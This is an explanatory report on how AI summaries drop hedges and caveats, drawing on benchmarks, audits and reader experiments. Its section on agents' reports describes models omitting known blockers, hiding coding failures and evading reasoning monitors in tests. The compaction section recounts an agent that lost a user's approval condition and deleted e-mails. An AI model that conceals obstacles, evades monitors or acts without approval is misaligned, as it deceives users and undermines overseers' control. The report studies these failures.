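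The change in style could mislead anyone measuring AI summaries, because a program that looked only for formal hedges would have rated these summaries as more cautious than their sources.

### A court ruling without its reasons

In law, the caveats often appear in the reasoning. A ruling that a contract is void helps a lawyer with a later case only if the lawyer knows which facts made the contract void.

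*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of 1,414 true-or-false questions based on Korean court documents, includes the example of a 2002 ruling in which Korea's Supreme Court held that a mortgage contract was void because one party lacked the mental capacity to agree to it. The court rejected the lower court's contrary reasoning. It explained what evidence supported the finding and why appearing in person and signing did not prove that the party had understood the contract.

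The summary in the question gave the correct outcome but left out the lower court's reasoning, the Supreme Court's answer to it and a point about the validity of the party's court filing. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, accepted the summary as accurate. A lawyer who relied on the summary might assume that a client's signature in person settles the matter, or that any evidence of low intelligence is enough to void a contract.

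The test's creators wrote the faulty summary, so the example shows that a model can miss such an omission, not that models write summaries like this one. The 13 models tested did badly on omissions in general. On average, they were right on 60% of questions about summaries with missing material, and would have scored 58% by always giving the more common answer. They were right on 86% of questions about summaries with invented material. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score but did little better than the others on omissions.

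The models had to answer almost immediately, without reasoning first, and each of those two percentages is based on only 55 statements. But the gap between additions and omissions matches the one Fox and colleagues found in clinical notes, where they tested different models in a different language. A law firm that used one model to check another's summaries would probably catch an invented precedent but miss an omitted condition.

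*Gavel* (2026) checks model-written case summaries against a list of the items that a good summary should contain. This method can reveal missing material, but no published test appears to count how many hedges and conditions AI summaries remove from court rulings or legal advice.

### Financial, engineering and intelligence documents

Finance has the closest equivalent to the medical tests. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini summarise 300 quarterly filings by large US companies to about 4% of their original length. They sorted the facts in each filing into headlines, context and boilerplate. Context was anything needed to interpret a headline, including caveats, comparisons and offsetting good or bad news.

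Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings and 9% of those in the summaries. If a filing contained 1,000 facts, 250 of them context, and its summary kept 100, nine of those 100 would be context. The summary would keep 3.6% of the context facts and 12.1% of the others. A context fact was therefore less than a third as likely to be kept as any other fact, a difference that shortening alone can't explain.

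Lee and colleagues also tested whether the summaries changed decisions. Two other models read each filing and chose a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company, then did the same with the summary. The choice changed for 31.5% of filings, compared with 7.0% when the models read the full filing again. Putting the missing context back restored the original choice in 37% of the changed cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in only 16% to 19%, so the missing context accounts for some of the changed decisions but probably not most.

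The effect was smaller for transcripts of calls with investors, which were shorter and whose summaries kept most of the context. Still, reading the summary instead of the transcript changed the choice in 24.9% of cases, while rereading the transcript changed it in 5.7%.

Language models made the decisions in this test, so the figures don't show what investors would do. The results don't support the prediction that summaries lean towards good news, because some models' summaries pushed the decision towards a bearish view and others pushed it towards a bullish one.

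*From Tokens to Semantics* lists errors in financial summaries in finer detail, with separate categories for dropped hedges and overly broad claims. If researchers published results for each category, readers could see how often financial summaries drop hedges, which they can't tell from results for the broad category of context.

No comparable test seems to exist in engineering, the field of the Columbia slide. *HARNESS* (2025) describes an AI system that writes risk reports for hazardous work at the US Department of Energy. GPT-4 graded 20 of the reports from 1 to 5 on clarity, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and specificity. They averaged 5.0 for accuracy but only 3.0 for completeness, and none of the five criteria covers whether a report preserves the uncertainty in its sources. The Columbia slide might also have scored well for accuracy, since it contained true statements and numbers.

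Intelligence analysis has a similar gap. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) scored AI reports on intelligence exercises by their overlap and similarity with reference texts. The scores were unusually high even between reports on different exercises, because all the reports shared themes and vocabulary. These measures can barely distinguish one plot from another, so they will not detect a change from "likely" to "almost certain".

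A proper test would be easier to build for intelligence assessments than for documents in most other fields. Because US analysts must follow a standard scale, a program could compare the probability terms and confidence levels in a summary with those in the original.

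## Why language models state claims more strongly

Randomness in word choice isn't the only reason models drop hedges. When Belem and colleagues removed that randomness by setting the temperature to 0, certainty distortion in rewrites of scientific findings rose by 9% to 20%, mostly because more rewrites sounded surer than their sources. Models therefore often give the surer wording the highest probability. Broad claims may have a different cause, since Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer of them at lower temperatures.

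A model might also strengthen claims that fit what it learned in training and weaken those that don't. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked models how strongly they supported or opposed each finding, then compared the answers with the direction and size of the distortion. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to explain the distortion.

Some of the distortion may be inaccuracy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer, and had them choose from fixed lists of phrases such as "very likely" and "highly uncertain". The models usually picked the same phrase for the same numbers, but the phrases often didn't follow the order of the numbers. They were worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was than how likely the event was, and giving them exact summary figures didn't fix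 the problem. But inaccuracy alone would probably weaken claims about as often as it strengthened them, so the tendency to strengthen them needs another explanation.

### Brevity

Hedges make sentences longer. "The results suggest that cold may harden the rubber" has nine words, and "Cold hardens the rubber" has four. A writer short of space can cut the hedges and still have a complete sentence about the same thing.

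Shortening doesn't fully explain the added certainty, because a rewrite can strengthen a claim without getting shorter, for example by changing "suggest" to "show". In a regression by Belem and colleagues, shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, but news-style rewrites still raised it more often than paraphrases after the researchers controlled for length, similarity of meaning and the model used. When the researchers looked only at news-style rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still stated about 45% to 55% of the findings with more certainty than the source did.

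The Japanese video summaries that Wake and colleagues studied lost conversational hedges but not formal ones. Length alone can't easily explain this difference either, since shortening the text should have reduced both kinds.

Length probably contributes, but the regression can't show how much. Removing a hedge for any reason shortens a sentence, so some short rewrites may be short because they lost a hedge. An experiment that changed only the word limit would isolate the effect of length.

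### Imitation of journalism

The same models produced the news-style rewrites and the paraphrases from the same findings, so the prompt must have caused the extra distortion in the news-style versions. Those versions were also about as close in meaning to their sources as the paraphrases were, so the distortion was not simply a result of going off topic.

Belem and colleagues suggest that models learn the conventions of each genre from their training text. Science journalists favour confident verbs such as "discovered", while radiologists have established ways to express degrees of uncertainty. This explanation fits the lower rates of distortion in radiology sentences. It fits the plain paraphrases of scientific findings less well, because hedging is normal in academic writing and the models still changed the certainty of many findings. It also doesn't explain why the models distorted more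 of the findings than human journalists did.

Language models may overgeneralise because scientists do. Peters and Chin-Yee note that researchers in many fields generalise beyond their evidence, and suggest that models absorb this tendency from training text much as they absorb gender and racial biases. Confirming this would require comparing models trained on text with and without such overgeneralisations, because summaries alone can't show where the tendency came from.

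### Sources that already overstate

A summary can also overstate certainty because its source does. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield compared sections of 14,149 papers from eight journals. He had gpt-oss-120b read each paper and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly it claimed its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion.

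In six of the journals, which covered subjects such as agronomy, electronics and healthcare, claims were weakest in the discussion and strongest in either the abstract or the conclusion. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. These results count against the earlier objection that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper.

Copyright and paywalls often keep models from accessing full papers, so their summaries could repeat the stronger claims in abstracts. Thelwall did not test this directly, because the model was given the whole paper when it rated each section and wrote no summaries. With more than a thousand papers from most of the journals, even a small difference between sections' ratings could be statistically significant.

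The experiment in *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts from cancer trials. The trials had found no statistically significant benefit on their main measure, but the abstracts described the treatment favourably anyway, a practice known as spin. Earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract, within 25 words of the original length. One original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the neutral version concluded that it was "not more effective".

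Twenty-two models read versions of abstracts with and without spin and rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Spin raised every model's rating by more than the average of 0.71 points it had added to human experts' ratings in an earlier study. The models also wrote plain-language summaries of both versions, and three of the models rated those summaries. Summaries of the spun abstracts scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher for benefit, depending on which model rated them. These gaps closely matched those for the abstracts themselves, so the summaries preserved the spin without adding much.

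The models in that study are now old, and the study didn't have patients read the summaries. But because only the wording of the abstracts differed, the experiment shows that an overstated source can produce an overstated summary. It doesn't explain why models state claims more strongly than the source does, the effect Belem and colleagues measured.

### Training on human ratings

Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate program, called a reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. If raters prefer confident answers, hedged ones score lower and the chatbot produces fewer of them.

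This can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose an unhedged answer over an equally good hedged one 57% of the time. In the usual mathematical model of such choices, the difference in reward, d, is the logarithm of the odds: ln(57/43), or 0.28. In the idealised theory of this kind of training,

odds after training = odds before training × e^(d/β)

β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With β = 0.1, the odds of the unhedged wording rise about 17-fold, so a model that hedged half its answers before training would hedge only about 6% afterwards. In practice, training may produce a much smaller shift.

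*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on whether raters have such a preference. It identifies features that predicted the winning answer in seven widely used sets of ratings, with length held constant. The table shows the features closest to hedging.

| Source of the ratings | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
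| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on circumstances | +1 point (not significant) |
| PRISM, on contentious subjects | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 points |

A drop of 14 points is about the size of the preference in the example above. But the PRISM raters leaned the other way, so people don't always prefer confidence. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, and the feature in the first row covers both honest doubt and dodging the question. A rater may reasonably mark down an answer that dodges, and a model may learn from this to avoid expressing doubt at all.

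*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a small bias against hedges in four older sets of ratings, one of which compared summaries. Raters chose answers with hedges 9% less often than plain ones, but they didn't favour words that stressed certainty. The study also compared versions of the same model families before and after training on ratings. The earlier versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the later ones expressed certainty more often.

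Reward models show the bias more clearly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of answers and changed nothing else. All five reward models they tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Four of the five were recent models, including the leader on a standard test.

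Raters may also find confidence easier to judge than accuracy, because checking whether a summary has dropped a "may" requires reading the source. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people under time pressure may rely on superficial features.

All this evidence is about chatbots expressing doubt in their own answers, as in "I'm not entirely sure". A reward model could penalise that and still tolerate "the results suggest", which reports a scientist's doubt. *Style over Substance?* (2026) comes closer to the second case by having language models review research papers. All three reviewers gave lower scores when hedges were added to confidently written versions of the papers. But they also gave lower scores when words of certainty were added to cautious versions. A program made both kinds of edit by rule, so the reviewers may have been reacting partly to clumsy prose.

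The closest test on summaries, *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026), measured emotional tone. It found that training on preferences weakened the sentiment in summaries by 25% to 40%, and attributed this to a preference for conservative answers. That preference does not necessarily lead to more hedges, because a sentence such as "The drug lowers blood pressure" is both neutral and certain.

Peters and Chin-Yee indirectly test whether training on ratings causes broad claims. They argue that if it does, a model still in development should make fewer of them. ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, made fewer than ChatGPT-4o. But this is only one model, and a preview may already have had much of the same training. The full GPT-5.4 is a counterexample, since when writing news it made scientific findings sound less certain more often than it made them sound more certain.

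A better test would be to give a model the same documents before and after training on ratings and count the hedges in its summaries. If both versions dropped equally many, training on ratings would not explain the loss. Belem and colleagues list this explanation as a hypothesis because the before-and-after comparison they cite used question answering, not rewriting.

### Scores that ignore omissions

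Some developers replace human raters with programs that check facts. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had a model write two nearly identical summaries of each document. One program scored each summary on whether the source supported it, and another on how closely its meaning matched the source's. They kept only the pairs on which both programs agreed, then trained the model to favour the higher-scoring summary in each pair. The model's summaries became more factually consistent.

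Such scores do little to reward a model for keeping a caveat. In one of the datasets, the task was to reduce news articles of about 430 words to about 23. Any extra statement could lower the score if it was wrong, but the first program, like the narrow faithfulness check described earlier, does not penalize a missing condition.

This kind of scoring could explain lost conditions, but by the same reasoning it should discourage certainty inflation, unless the programs miss small changes in wording. A report that cold *may* harden rubber doesn't support the statement that it does, so a program that detected the difference would penalise the stronger version. It would accept a hedged version of a firm claim. Ye and colleagues set out to improve factual consistency, not to count lost caveats. A direct test would train two copies of a summariser, one with a penalty for missing caveats and one without.

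### Which explanations have support, and which apply to people

Experiments on rewriting or summarising directly support only the explanations based on genre and on overstated sources. The evidence for the other explanations is incomplete to varying degrees.

| Explanation | Evidence | Would it affect a human summariser? |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Correlation only, and rewrites of equal length also inflate | Yes |
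| Imitation of journalism | Experiment with the same findings and different prompts | Yes |
| Overstated sources | Experiment with the same trials and different wording | Yes |
| Human ratings | Experiments on reward models, but none on hedges in summaries | Partly, if editors or readers prefer confident writing |
| Scores that ignore omissions | Plausible for lost conditions, but untested | Partly, if an editor checks only what is on the page |

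Journalists whose cautious stories never reach the front page may learn to state claims more strongly, much as a language model can when trained with a reward model. Spin also influences people, though it influenced the cancer specialists less than the models. Overstatement is still avoidable despite these pressures, as the *NEJM Journal Watch* experts in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee showed.

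## What is known from AI summaries in everyday use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the documents and the prompts. Most people see AI summaries in search engines, chatbots and workplace software, which find their own sources and leave it to the reader to open them. Auditors have measured how often some of these products make mistakes, but none of the reported error rates measures how often summaries drop caveats. The rates therefore give only indirect evidence of how often everyday summaries hide uncertainty.

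### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to study how chatbots answer questions about the news. For the EBU's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists judged more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

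Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI-generated answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that 81% of answers had a problem when minor faults were included.

Much of the total comes from Gemini, which had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. A gap that wide suggests that the choice of assistant mattered a good deal, although all four had problems. In its press release, the EBU (2025) called the problem systemic and not tied to any one assistant.

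The study by the EBU and BBC had no separate category for lost caveats. Its full report has chapters on sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context, among other things. A missing caveat might count as a context error, or as an accuracy error if it made the answer wrong. ASIS International mentions answers that presented opinion or satire as fact, which is a loss of this kind, but gives no rate for it.

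The report also has a chapter on over-confidence. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists "over-confident tone" as a separate fault under "operational issues", next to inappropriate tone and refusals to answer. Even a count of confident-sounding answers would include both lost caveats and cases in which the assistant overrated its own knowledge.

The judges had some interest in the outcome because they worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for audiences and were pressing regulators to act. The products have also changed since. The share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in its part of the larger one.

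### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are answers that Google displays above its search results, with links to the pages they draw on. Google says more than 2 billion people see them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 produced an overview. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages.

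| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms or by inference | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Two people rechecked 100 of the verdicts and overturned two. The true rate could be lower, because the researchers' program did not read social media posts or videos. If those had supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The true rate could also be lower because some weather forecasts and school closures had changed by the time the program saved the pages.

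In this table, "omitted" describes a claim that appears in the overview but not in the sources, which is nearly the opposite of an omission in a summary. Like the narrow faithfulness check described earlier, the audit could not detect a caveat that an overview left out.

Some of the claims that Xu and colleagues labelled "vague" and counted as supported probably leave out uncertainty that was in their sources. In their example, an overview stated that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, or gave the event's usual length as about three and a half hours. The pages supported only an estimate, but the overview presented it as a scheduled time. That error is unlikely to harm anyone, but a claim that presented the usual course of an illness as what will happen would also be counted as supported. The published results don't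 show how many of the 4,271 vague claims have this problem.

Google cuts long overviews short until the user clicks "Show more". The researchers' program always clicked it, so the audit included text, and possibly caveats, that many users never see. Overviews also make users less likely to find those caveats at the source. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

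Half of the searches in this audit were about sport. Only 74 of the overviews were about health, and these had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found much less support in 3,474 overviews on medical questions. Only about half of their 24,060 statements had citations that the researchers could check, and another fifth were factual statements with no citation. An automated checker, HallOumi, found support for 47.1% of the statements it could score. Because HallOumi was stricter than human coders, the researchers corrected the figure to 56.7% (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%).

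One audit therefore implies that about 5% of health claims lack support, and the other implies about 43%. Much of the gap probably arises because Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas the medical audit compared each statement with its own citations. The lower figure is a better guide to whether Google had some basis for a claim, while the higher one is closer to what patients find when they click the link beside a statement to see under what conditions it applies. They will often find a page that doesn't support the statement at all.

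### A hospital record tool

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, an AI tool in use at a group of seven hospitals. The tool summarises a patient's notes inside the hospital's record software. They evaluated a sample of 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters.

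The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into small factual units and checked them for hallucinations, meaning content that the record does not support. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on 5 more, where its results matched doctors' judgements for 97% of 295 units. They then ran it on the other 671 summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about seven per summary.

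Five summaries are a small sample for judging a detector. If every disagreement with the doctors was a false alarm, and the same held for the other summaries, the true rate would be nearer 9%. Yesil Science treats each flagged unit as an invented fact, but the detector might also flag a real finding that the summary overstated. Yesil Science does not report a separate count of lost caveats.

On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient, a result that has more to do with missing caveats than the error rate does. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be unfair, since notes in a long record often repeat each other or concern old problems. But if a radiologist wrote "possible" in a note the tool didn't use, better wording in the summary won't restore that caveat.

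When the tool summarised the same record twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Whether a doctor sees a particular caveat may therefore depend partly on which version the tool produced.

In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as distrust. But a typical summary contained about seven flagged statements, so the figure could equally mean that nearly half of the clinicians trusted the tool too much.

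### Agents' reports on their own work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing a program and running tests, and then tells the user what it did. That report is a summary of the session record. Like the NASA managers, the user has to act on a short account of work they did not follow.

Suppose someone asks an agent for a company's total sales from twelve regional files. One file is missing, so the agent adds up the other eleven and reports the sum. The arithmetic is right, but the user will think the sum covers the whole company unless the agent mentions the missing file.

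OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on most tests of whether they behave as intended. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work. OpenAI's safety report for the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". According to the card's overview, as relayed by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles". They had this information and left it out, rather than failing to notice it.

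It is unclear how often AI reports omit failures in ordinary work. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a news report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but points out that this is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 2% would be a nuisance, while a rise from 20% to 40% would make the reports nearly useless as evidence that a job is finished. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can report obstacles when told to.

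Other kinds of honesty had been improving. In one test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model was a third as likely as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misstate what it could do. In the same announcement, OpenAI says it trained the model to "pull only the context that matters" into its documents. This shortens the documents, but it also means that the model selects which caveats to include, and the announcement gives no error rate for that selection.

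A supervisor who doubts an agent's report can check the record of commands and changed files, or have another program monitor the reasoning the agent writes down as it works. This monitoring has become less dependable. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitors better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the evidence of evasion by the earlier model came largely from tests that told it to evade monitors, which is some reassurance about everyday use.

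### Conditions lost when an agent's memory is condensed

Agents also write summaries for themselves. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session can fill it. Many agents then use "compaction", in which the model summarises the session so far and continues from the summary. If the user said at the start, "Don't delete anything without asking me", the agent will keep following that instruction only if it appears in the summary or in other text the model still sees.

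After compaction, the model itself reads the summary, and it may have no sign that a missing condition ever existed. A person reading a report that left out a caveat might at least find it odd that the report mentions no limits. A long session can also go through compaction several times, and the condition could be lost at any of them.

OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted repair failed. It says earlier models also sometimes lost track of "earlier constraints" because they treated a message sent during the task as a new goal. Codex now has an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of the session, including material that its notes left out. The search can recover a forgotten condition if the model has some reason to look for one.

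At least one user has publicly described an agent losing a condition in this way. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that she had asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The agent lost her instruction and began deleting e-mails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The diagnosis is Yue's own, and a single case can't show how common the problem is, but this is what one would expect if a summary dropped a condition.

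### The search for documented harm

Yue's deleted e-mails were a small loss. No official inquiry appears to have traced a death, an injury or a large financial loss to a caveat missing from an AI summary, so there is no AI case comparable to the investigation of the Columbia slide.

A lack of reported harm from AI summaries is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because people who rely on a summary usually don't know that a caveat is missing and so have no reason to report it.

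Busy people may check less when a draft reads well. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions in New York, in which junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones. The senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones, so the lighter editing does not seem to reflect better drafts. If doctors let visible errors through, they are unlikely to notice missing caveats.

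Most bad decisions also turn out well. In the pump example, the engineer who reads "2 of 200" and skips the inspection makes the wrong choice, but a seal that leaks 5% of the time holds on 19 mornings out of 20, and nobody investigates those mornings. When the seal does leak, it looks like ordinary bad luck, and if a person signed off the decision, investigators may well blame that person's judgement.

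An investigator who suspected the summary might not be able to recover it. The Columbia Board had the slides, e-mails and meeting transcripts, but a search overview can disappear when the user closes the page, and the cited pages may change within hours, as the weather pages did in the audit by Xu and colleagues. Running the tool again does not reliably reproduce the original. At the rate found for the hospital tool, the new summary would differ in meaning about six times in ten, and it might include the caveat that the doctor never saw.

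Comparing large groups of patients could reveal harm that no single case proves, but the groups would have to be very large. Suppose 1% of patients normally suffer a complication, and missing caveats raise this to 1.1%. In a hospital system that treats a million patients a year, that would be 1,000 extra complications. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 163,000 patients with AI summaries and as many without, while the hospital preprint covered only 445 encounters.

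## How readers decide when uncertainty is missing

Proving harm from hospital records would take hundreds of thousands of patients, but an experiment on readers can be much smaller. Researchers could give some doctors a summary with hedges and others the same summary without them, then compare their decisions. Published experiments come close to this design. A few test what people remember or choose after reading a summary. Others test how people react to the wording of a single claim, or to a chatbot's answer with no source document, so they apply to summaries only by analogy.

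### Experiments with summaries

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether an inaccurate summary can change what people remember of something they saw. In the study, 328 people watched a 25-second animation in which a red car turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. Some people saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield sign. One or two days later, everyone read a summary of the video that named either the right sign or the wrong one, and then answered questions about what they had seen.

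Of the people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one, which is worse than guessing between two options. Nearly all participants (96.6%) correctly remembered whether it was day or night in the video, so they had not forgotten all of it.

The gap of 39 points isn't all damage, because the accurate summary also gave the answer to people who had never noticed the sign. A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose that the same share of readers, f, took their answer from the summary in both groups, and that the rest relied on memory and were right with probability a. Then

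f + (1 − f)a = 0.836 and (1 − f)a = 0.448

which gives f = 0.39 and a = 0.73. On these assumptions, people who read no summary would have scored about 73%. The misleading summary therefore cost 28 points and the accurate one added 10.

People accepted the wrong sign about equally often whether the researchers attributed the summary to an AI or to a person, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Their trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either.

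SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) points out that the researchers, not the models, introduced the wrong signs by editing AI-written text. In a separate test, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 20 summaries of the clips, and 19 left out the collision. Anyone who had watched the video would probably notice that omission. But a changed road sign is small and plausible, as is a change from "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", so the experiment is a reasonable model for a lost hedge. It is a poorer model for a lost condition, because a summary that leaves out the temperature of a seal test doesn't replace it with a false statement.

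The result casts doubt on the usual safeguard of having a person approve the summary before anyone relies on it. That person often checks it against memory. Doctors sign AI-drafted notes after a consultation, and according to SmarterArticles, police officers in several US states file reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio. If reading the draft changes what the doctor or officer remembers, the draft will match their memory.

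Reviewers also read the draft at an unfortunate time, just before deciding whether it is right. In 1978 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues reported experiments with 1,242 people in which misleading information had a larger effect when it came just before a memory test than when it came straight after the event. It would be safer to compare the draft with the recording, or with notes the reviewer made before reading it.

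False statements in a summary may also weaken people's memory of the true ones. In an experiment at the MIT Media Lab, 180 people read three articles, and some then read AI summaries or discussed the articles with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chats included false details. The Deccan Herald reported that people who received misleading summaries or chats remembered less of the real information and were less confident about what they did remember. According to *slip through the chat*, a blog post about the experiment, false memories were 2.92 times as likely after a misleading conversation as after reading the original text alone. Questioning an AI about a document is therefore not automatically safer than reading an AI summary of it.

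These experiments tested memory rather than decisions. The closest evidence on decisions comes from a shopping study described in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. People said they would buy a product 52.3% of the time after reading the original reviews, and 83.7% of the time after reading positive AI summaries. The researchers concluded that even subtle changes in framing can distort what people buy. But a summary also differs from a set of reviews in length, tone and accuracy, so the 31-point gap can't all be attributed to missing caveats. The study also measured only what participants said they would buy.

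### How people read a claim without its hedge

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters and his colleagues tested the effect of wording alone. They wrote each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine in three ways. The first was a generic claim, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The second put the claim in the past tense, and the third added "might" or "the study suggests". They asked 432 people and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate on five-point scales how many people each claim applied to, how credible it was and how much impact it had, meaning how likely the reader was to read more about the finding, share it or use it in their own thinking.

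On average, hedged claims scored 0.30 points lower than generic ones for breadth, 0.14 lower for credibility and 0.07 lower for impact. Removing a hedge therefore made a claim sound broader but hardly changed what people expected to do with it. The averages include the chatbots' ratings, and few of the claims called for a decision. The effect could be larger for a doctor deciding how to treat a patient.

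The differences between groups of readers were often larger. The table compares each group's ratings of generic claims with those of laypeople, defined as people without a postgraduate degree.

| Group | Breadth | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Highly educated people from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, though there were only 39 of them. If this holds up, the caution comes from knowing the field rather than from education in general. A cardiologist might think of some of the caveats missing from a summary of a heart trial, while a hospital manager with a doctorate in engineering might not. The chatbots' responses were the least sceptical, which is a concern when one AI agent acts on another's summary.

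Psychologists also responded more to wording than laypeople did. When a claim changed from the generic form to the past tense, they lowered their ratings of how broadly it applied by about half a point more. A summary that turns every finding into a generic claim therefore removes a cue from the readers who use it most. Laypeople read even past-tense claims as fairly general, so a summary that keeps the original tense may not stop them from overgeneralising.

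Most people want at least some kinds of hedge. The researchers asked people how best to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of those who expressed a preference, 64% favoured "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% favoured the generic version. "Might" was unpopular because people found it vague, and one wrote that it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". ChatGPT-5, however, chose the generic version in 26 of 50 runs.

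### Experiments with AI answers

A reader who finds the evidence insufficient can decline to judge, which in medicine may mean ordering another test. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

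Some participants had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked questions that it almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be sensible. In three of the experiments, they paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

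| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the four experiments before experiment 4, people had to ask for the advice. In experiment 4 it appeared automatically, as AI answers do above search results, and the effect was about as strong.

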